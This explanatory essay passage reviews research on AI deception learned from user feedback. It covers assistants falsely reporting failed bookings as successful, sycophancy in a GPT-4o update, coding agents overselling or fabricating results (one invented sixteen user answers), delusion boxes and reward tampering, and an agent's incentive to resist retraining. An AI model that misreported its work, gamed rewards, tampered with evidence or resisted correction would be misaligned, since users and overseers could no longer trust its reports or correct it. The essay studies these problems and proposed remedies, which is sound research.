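A better test of rewarded deception would give the system clear evidence that it has failed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this in one of four simulated settings. A user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the assistant's booking tool returns an error message. The user can't see the message and tends to give bad feedback if the assistant mentions it. Other language models played the users, and training repeatedly adjusted the assistant, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to get more positive feedback.

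The assistant was almost entirely well behaved at first. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, to question whether they should travel at all, or to ask for more details as if it hadn't yet tried to book. Plain error can't explain this, because the assistant had received the failure message and had reported such failures before training. Training also changed the content of its reports, not just how persuasive they were.

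Williams and colleagues' main experiments don't include the obvious control, which would be to train another copy of the assistant with users who can see the failed booking. Their attempted remedy provides some similar evidence. They used another language model to identify harmful conversations, and removed the ones it flagged from the training data. The assistant stopped learning to lie about bookings, but users still gave bad feedback when they heard about errors, so it learned to avoid mentioning them by steering people away from booking.

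In a second setting, simulated users told a chatbot about a harmful urge, such as wanting to use drugs. Susceptible users gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged them, and the rest didn't. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background, without needing an explicit statement that they were gullible. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

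This is fairly strong evidence that the feedback shaped the behaviour, because the same trained model treated nearly identical users differently according to how they were likely to rate it. Neither a general increase in persuasiveness nor ignorance of the dangers of drugs would produce that difference. But the chatbot was validating a bad idea rather than reporting a false result, so the 2 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to bookings, where all users are in much the same position because none of them can see the error.

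Such targeting is also hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent susceptible users. Adding ordinary safety training didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the test scores.

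The main weakness of these experiments is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback. The results therefore show what training does when such users exist, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings are unrealistic, but argue that this matters less because of the result about small minorities. Their argument is persuasive for the chatbot that encourages harmful urges. The booking case needs less defending because it assumes only that people prefer good news and can't see the tool's output.

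### Claims made without regard to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined *bullshit* as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLHF makes language models indifferent to the truth in this way. It used two small Llama models that an earlier project had trained to satisfy users of a simulated shop.

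In each scenario, a shopper wants a product with a particular feature and can see only the prices. The assistant has private information about the products. Liang and colleagues made three versions of 1,200 scenarios, in which this information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the question open. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the shopper. These are the results for one of the two models:

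| The assistant's information about the feature | Claims the product has it, before RLHF | Claims the product has it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose a shopper thinks a product is as likely to have a feature as not, and the assistant has information that settles the question. If the assistant says the product has the feature, her confidence should rise from 50 to 88 per cent before RLHF, but only to 59 per cent after it. The assistant's claim became weak evidence, yet its ratings improved. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of its responses got the top score of 5, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48 per cent increase.

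This experiment controls well for plain error because the researchers decided what information the assistant had. They also asked the model in a multiple-choice question whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability of its answer as its belief. Training changed the model's claims much more than these beliefs. When the information was missing, the model truthfully said it didn't know 62 per cent of the time before RLHF and 10 per cent afterwards.

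False claims increased most where the truth would have disappointed the shopper, which fits rewarded deception better than a mere improvement in style. But the model may have learned just to say yes, rather than when to lie, though it deceived the shoppers in either case. When a feature was missing, the model still said so about a quarter of the time, and it was more likely to claim a feature when the product had it. Frankfurt's idea of indifference to the truth seems about right here.

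Comparing the models before and after RLHF shows that training caused the change, but not whether any kind of further training would have had the same effect. To find out, we would need to train a copy on how well the purchase turned out. RLHS, the project that produced these models, tried something close to this by delaying the ratings.

Some of the most damaging answers were literally true. *Paltering* means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by praising a fund's past returns and omitting its high risks. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of the choices evaluators made after talking to the assistant. On their scale, paltering reduced that value by 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, more than any other kind. Checking only for false sentences would not detect it. These estimates are less secure than the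 figures in the table, because people often disagreed about how to classify the answers.

### Flattery in a released product

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users *sycophancy*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

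The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' reactions.

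OpenAI therefore used users' approval both as part of the reward during training and as evidence that the training had worked. The trial could hardly show that clicks were a poor guide to quality, since it relied on clicks and similar signs of approval. The testers' unease was the only independent evidence, and OpenAI now says it should have given it more attention.

We can't tell from this how much the clicks contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare the two models. OpenAI doesn't mention such a comparison in its account and describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The case looks most like persuasion without accuracy, because the model became more agreeable and OpenAI doesn't report that the model concealed anything it had found out. But this is only a guess, because no one measured how often the model told users something false.

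There is better evidence that people reward flattery. In two of the studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants got advice from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about. An exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict and their point of view less often.

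Neither model was trained on the participants' ratings, so the study can't show that ratings cause flattery, but it does show that training a model on these scores would favor the flattering advice. The independent measure here is also a willingness to act, and someone may reasonably decide not to make peace. Researchers could test whether the flattery misled people by using disputes in which the facts are known and checking whether participants came away with false beliefs about what happened.

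### False reports of finished work in 2026

The models in the training experiments are small and now old. More recent evidence comes from *coding agents*, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision and then report what they did to the user. Like the message from Mara's assistant, these reports matter because many users read them and not the work itself.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and the researchers' own use of coding agents. Another model, Claude Opus 5, read each record and looked for *overselling*. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence available to the agent showed. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each case that Opus 5 marked as severe and tried to make the best argument in the agent's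 defence. The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions.

That rate is low for one session, but if sessions were independent, someone who ran a hundred of them would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one severe case. In one example, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a design, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time, saved the answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary of them. The user replied that they were confused because nobody had asked them anything.

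The scoring rules separate mistakes from fabrication. A case doesn't count as severe if the agent misread a test result or reasonably assumed that a step ran. It can count as severe if the agent reported a result for which it had no source, even without evidence that it knew the claim was false. The 16 invented answers belong in this second group, since an empty reply contains nothing to misread. Another agent listed a link on a web page as "verified" although it couldn't see the page without logging in. This counted as overselling but not as severe, because the agent had written the link itself and had good reason to think it was there.

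Plain error is unlikely to explain most of the severe cases if the scoring models applied the rules correctly. The researchers checked samples by hand and revised the rules, but a language model still made most of the judgements. The sessions also don't show why agents oversell. Training may have rewarded confident summaries, or agents may write them because finished jobs in their training text usually end with one. We can't tell from this data which agent is the most honest, because different agents worked on different kinds of sessions.

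Developers' own tests suggest that the rate of false reports can differ greatly between models. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety document that Anthropic published with these models in June 2026. It gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand and come from a developer's test of its own models, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, dishonest summaries became about 14 times rarer, and training need not produce frequent false reports. We can't compare the 4.6 per cent directly with the 1.8 per cent from real sessions, because the first is a rate of dishonest summaries in a test and the second counts only severe cases in ordinary use.

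R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the model before its release and detected so much cheating that it couldn't produce a usable measurement. Cheating on an automatic test differs from misleading a person because a program gives the score, but anyone who relied on that score would still have a false belief about what the model had done.

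In ordinary use, the most capable coding agents of mid-2026 seldom report unfinished work as finished, but they do it often enough to matter, and the rate depends heavily on the model and the test. The evidence on these agents lacks the control with a true reward that Wen and colleagues ran on much smaller models. A developer could train two copies of a current agent, one on people's ratings of its summaries and one on whether the work was done, and then count how often each copy reports tests that it never ran.

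## Ways to reward the result and not the impression

Belief-aware training still relies on Mara's ratings, then corrects for what she believed. Other researchers have tried to score something closer to what happened to the tapes, or to make her evidence match the facts more closely.

### Agents that can edit their own evidence

The problem arises even without a person to deceive. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents would do with a *delusion box*, meaning any device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them.

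| Agent | What it scores for | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement-learning** | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| **Goal-seeking** | Observations that match a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the matching observations itself |
| **Prediction-seeking** | Correctly predicting its next observation | Produces something easy to predict |
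| **Knowledge-seeking** | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Mostly leaves it alone |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of *r* without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives probability *P* to the box's existence. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). So the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 has to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 has to be about 91 per cent sure. Doing well at the real task only delays the switch, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and not all of the arguments are full proofs.

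The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because observations it programmed itself teach it nothing new. But according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent may prefer the real world if the box can't produce truly random observations and the agent can't already predict its surroundings. In any case, few people want an assistant that cares only about learning.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, but point out that it can still reason and receive information. It only has to fake the reward signal, so it could still know that the tapes had burned. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its view of the world, which is closer to Mara taking the pill.

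### Scoring the modelled world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing the score in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed. It then scores the state of the world in that model, not its latest observation. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them.

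Hibbard's first worked example is a tiny world with three switches. They change in a fixed pattern, which has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking at each step. The agent can see two of the switches and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a simple delusion box that lets it override its view of the first two. But without real observations, it can't tell when the pattern has broken. Its guesses would be right only about two-thirds of the time after 100 steps, and eventually no better than a coin toss, so it leaves its view alone. Hibbard notes that if the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would have no further reason to look.

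The same reasoning applies to the forged receipt. If an agent scores plans by the predicted state of the tapes in its model, it will predict that forging the receipt leaves the tapes unsaved and give that plan a low score, however convincing the receipt is. This removes the motive to forge, as long as the score depends on the part of the model that represents the tapes.

This is hard to ensure, because the agent learns the model after its designers have written the scoring rule. The designers have to describe what they want, and a program has to find what fits that description in the finished model. Hibbard's example is a score that depends on whether John Smith is healthy. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard concedes that the approach won't work in every environment, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions. A wrong match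 would be more dangerous than no match. If "the recordings survive" matched the part of the model that tracks the archive's catalogue rather than the recordings, the agent would have a reason to falsify the catalogue.

The description can also specify the wrong thing. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a score can depend on the state of the world and still reward self-delusion. If the score is based on the reward signal the agent receives, the agent can get the highest score by fixing that signal at its maximum. Likewise, *Mara believes that the tapes survive* is a state of the world, and an agent that scored outcomes by whether she believed this would forge the receipt.

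*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out more exactly what such a score requires. In one example, an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds to the camera. If the agent shares that camera with the program that computes its reward, the pictures also block the agent's view of where it is going. If the program has a separate camera, the agent can cover it with pictures and still see. Mara's assistant is like the agent with its own camera, because it sees the tapes and she sees only the receipt.

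Everitt and colleagues show that basing the reward on the agent's beliefs can remove the incentive to tamper, but only if the reward program reads those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores 90 per cent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order, the same belief is stored as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward program rewards the opposite outcome. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent the training. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that removes this incentive by having the agent plan as if it will always use its current model.

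The agent's beliefs also have to include the fact the reward depends on. An agent that learns by predicting its observations has no reason to keep track of something that will never affect them. If nobody will ever play the tapes or check on them, its model may not represent whether they survived. The reward program can partly compensate by rewarding the agent only when the evidence is clear, which gives it a reason to play the copies.

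### Ratings after the consequences

Another approach keeps the rating but lets the evaluator learn more before giving it. Waiting a year for Mara's answer made forgery less rewarding than open work. Developers can't wait that long for every rating, so *RLHS* simulates what happens next.

Its main experiments use the same kind of imaginary shop as *Machine Bullshit*, with three products in each scenario. A larger language model plays a shopper who questions the chatbot and then buys one product or nothing. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the service right after this decision. In hindsight training, the shopper first learns something about the outcome, such as whether the new television has the resolution it was supposed to have.

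The researchers measured how well each purchase turned out. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose product lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. As ordinary training went on, satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero, which means that, on average, the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction and the score both rose.

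The researchers then tested both kinds of model on 200 people, with half talking to each kind. Participants gave one rating after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
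| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would find almost no difference between the models and might choose the worse one. The first ratings of the hindsight-trained model also correlated with how well the purchase turned out, while those of the other model showed no significant correlation. So how far we can trust a rating depends partly on how the rated system was trained.

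The study is good evidence that people can be equally happy with good and bad advice until they find out what they bought. But it is less realistic than it sounds, because participants chose from a few set questions and got answers the models had written in advance.

The researchers argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate, because the simulator needn't use what the chatbot told the shopper. The chatbot then can't improve the predicted outcome just by sounding optimistic. This removes an incentive to mislead, but the simulator's errors can still do harm. If it consistently overrates a brand, training will favour a chatbot that steers people towards that brand.

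Hindsight also helps only when the evaluator learns the outcome. Shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so someone who left because the chatbot falsely said that no suitable television was in stock never learned of the mistake. Similarly, in an accurate simulation of her next ten years, Mara might never ask the archive for a tape, and the forger would keep its high rating. To penalise the forgery, the simulation would have to show an evaluator something that Mara would never discover. Researchers can do this in the imaginary shop because they know every product's features, and *RLHS* includes a version that reveals all of them. For the tapes, somebody would first have to find out whether the copies exist.

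### Asking the system what it knows

The assistant may be the only one who knows whether it achieved the result. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get such knowledge out of an AI system when nobody can check the answer. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. Part of the system, called the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose plans that look good to them. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

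To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. We could train it on simple cases where people know the answer. But in those cases a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor represents as true, would do no better than a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would conclude.

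| What happens in the vault | What a person watching would think | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is. | It is there. | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view. | It is gone. | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake. | It is there. | No | Yes |

People can give reliable answers for training only in the first two rows, where the reporters agree. If people also label some cases like the third row wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes. In Mara's case, the direct translator would tell us whether the tapes survived, while the human simulator would tell us whether she would believe they had.

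The obvious remedy is to find better training examples. For instance, someone could tamper with the vault in ways that fool other people and then label the results correctly. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but one that simulated an observer who checked for every trick a person could think of would get them right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

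AI systems could teach people more science to help them label harder cases, but Christiano and colleagues worry that this might take far more computing power than training the vault system did. People could also try to adopt the predictor's picture of the world, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". This resembles Hibbard's difficulty in finding John Smith's health in a model that the agent built for itself.

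Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. The standard is deliberately severe, and a method that doesn't meet it might still work on the systems we actually build. The group hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022.

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises several later experiments. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that track the truth even when its answers can't be trusted. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple measurements of the models' middle layers often still recovered the correct answer. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word, while denying that they knew it.

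These experiments support the assumption that a model's answers can misrepresent information the model contains. But Mallen and colleagues planted the mistakes and knew the right answers, so they could check whether their measurements worked. Wen and colleagues found that a similar method did little better than guessing when the errors came from ordinary RLHF. The vault is harder still, because nobody has the right answers for the cases that matter.

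*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model to respond under oversight of varying quality. At deployment, users ask it for the response that would suit an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will use what it knows to meet a higher standard than any evaluator applied in training. But a model could instead learn to simulate a somewhat sharper human observer, and the attack on the transistors would still fool such a reporter.

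### Rewarding confessions

It should be easier to get a system to report on its own conduct than on facts nobody understands. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to admit when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. The research paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, defines a *confession* as a separate report that the model gives on request after its original answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks, but a quarter of the time they instead trained it to report whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy during the task.

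Mara's example shows why rewarding the confession separately matters. Suppose the assistant files a confidential statement about each job. It earns 2 points if the statement is accurate, and what it says doesn't affect its score for the job itself. Open work then earns 6 + 2 = 8, while forging the receipt and confessing earns 8.5 + 2 = 10.5. The assistant still does better by forging, but somebody now knows about it and can correct the record.

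If Mara reads the statement and lowers the rating, the forger loses the 9.5 points that her belief was worth and gains only 2 for its honesty. It would score higher by forging and lying about it. So developers can safely use confessions to find out how often a system cheats, but if they also use them to punish cheating during training, they may teach it to stop confessing. Once they know what to look for, they could check for cheating in other ways, although this takes more work.

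Confessions also need a grader who can tell which are accurate. This may be fairly easy if the grader can read a complete log of what the system did. Otherwise, training will reward confessions that sound honest, which is the human simulator problem again. A system also can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed.

### Assistants that share the person's goal

In an *assistance game*, the person and the assistant share one reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. If Mara wants the tapes to survive, the assistant gets no reward for a forged receipt, however pleased she is with it.

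*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the world. It returns to the example of installing CUDA, where RLHF could teach an agent to hide error messages. In this version, logging is off by default and the installation works half the time. Afterwards, the user can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when CUDA works and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant shares her reward, so its best policy is to turn logging on and let her see any errors.

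Emmons and colleagues prove that such an assistant should sometimes keep information from the user. They say that an action *interferes* with her observations if some other action would give her more information and have the same effects on everything else. An assistant that knows nothing the user doesn't know never has to interfere if she plays optimally. But interfering can be an assistant's best choice in three situations.

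An incentive to hide information arises when the assistant knows something that it can't tell the user. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, and the assistant knows which of them will work with her other software. If it can only remove items from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. She then knows less about what is available, but she chooses a version that works. In a simulated shopping game, Emmons and colleagues found that the more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products. If the assistant could tell the user what it knows, it wouldn't need to hide anything. But Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

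An assistant may also interfere to find out what she wants. Suppose it will later have to choose her a computer built around either graphics cards or ordinary processors. Today, only two computers are available, both of the ordinary kind, so her choice between them wouldn't show which kind she prefers. The assistant could make one of them look like a graphics computer and see which she picks. It would have no reason to do this if she could tell it her preferences directly.

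Finally, withholding information may help someone who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues describe a user who must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume she chooses by the same formula that RLHF uses, so she makes more mistakes when the difference is small. With β equal to 1, she gets an average of about 3.86 with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary. The gain is small, and many people would call the summary good editing.

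Emmons and colleagues speak of interference instead of deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still assign the right probabilities. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. The fake graphics computer is harder to excuse, because a user who trusts the screen will believe something false, and the assistant causes that belief in order to learn her preferences. If it does this regularly, it deceives her, even though its goal is the same as hers.

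The approach depends on how the assistant interprets what people do. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that learn a person's goal by assuming that she acts more or less rationally to achieve it. The designer has to supply this assumption because the agent never observes her true goal, so it can't check whether the assumption holds. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction that it should have accepted, or mistake silence for approval. For example, Mara might listen to a poor copy of one of her father's songs and politely say nothing. An assistant that assumes people always complain about bad work would conclude that she is happy with the copy, and make the rest the same way.
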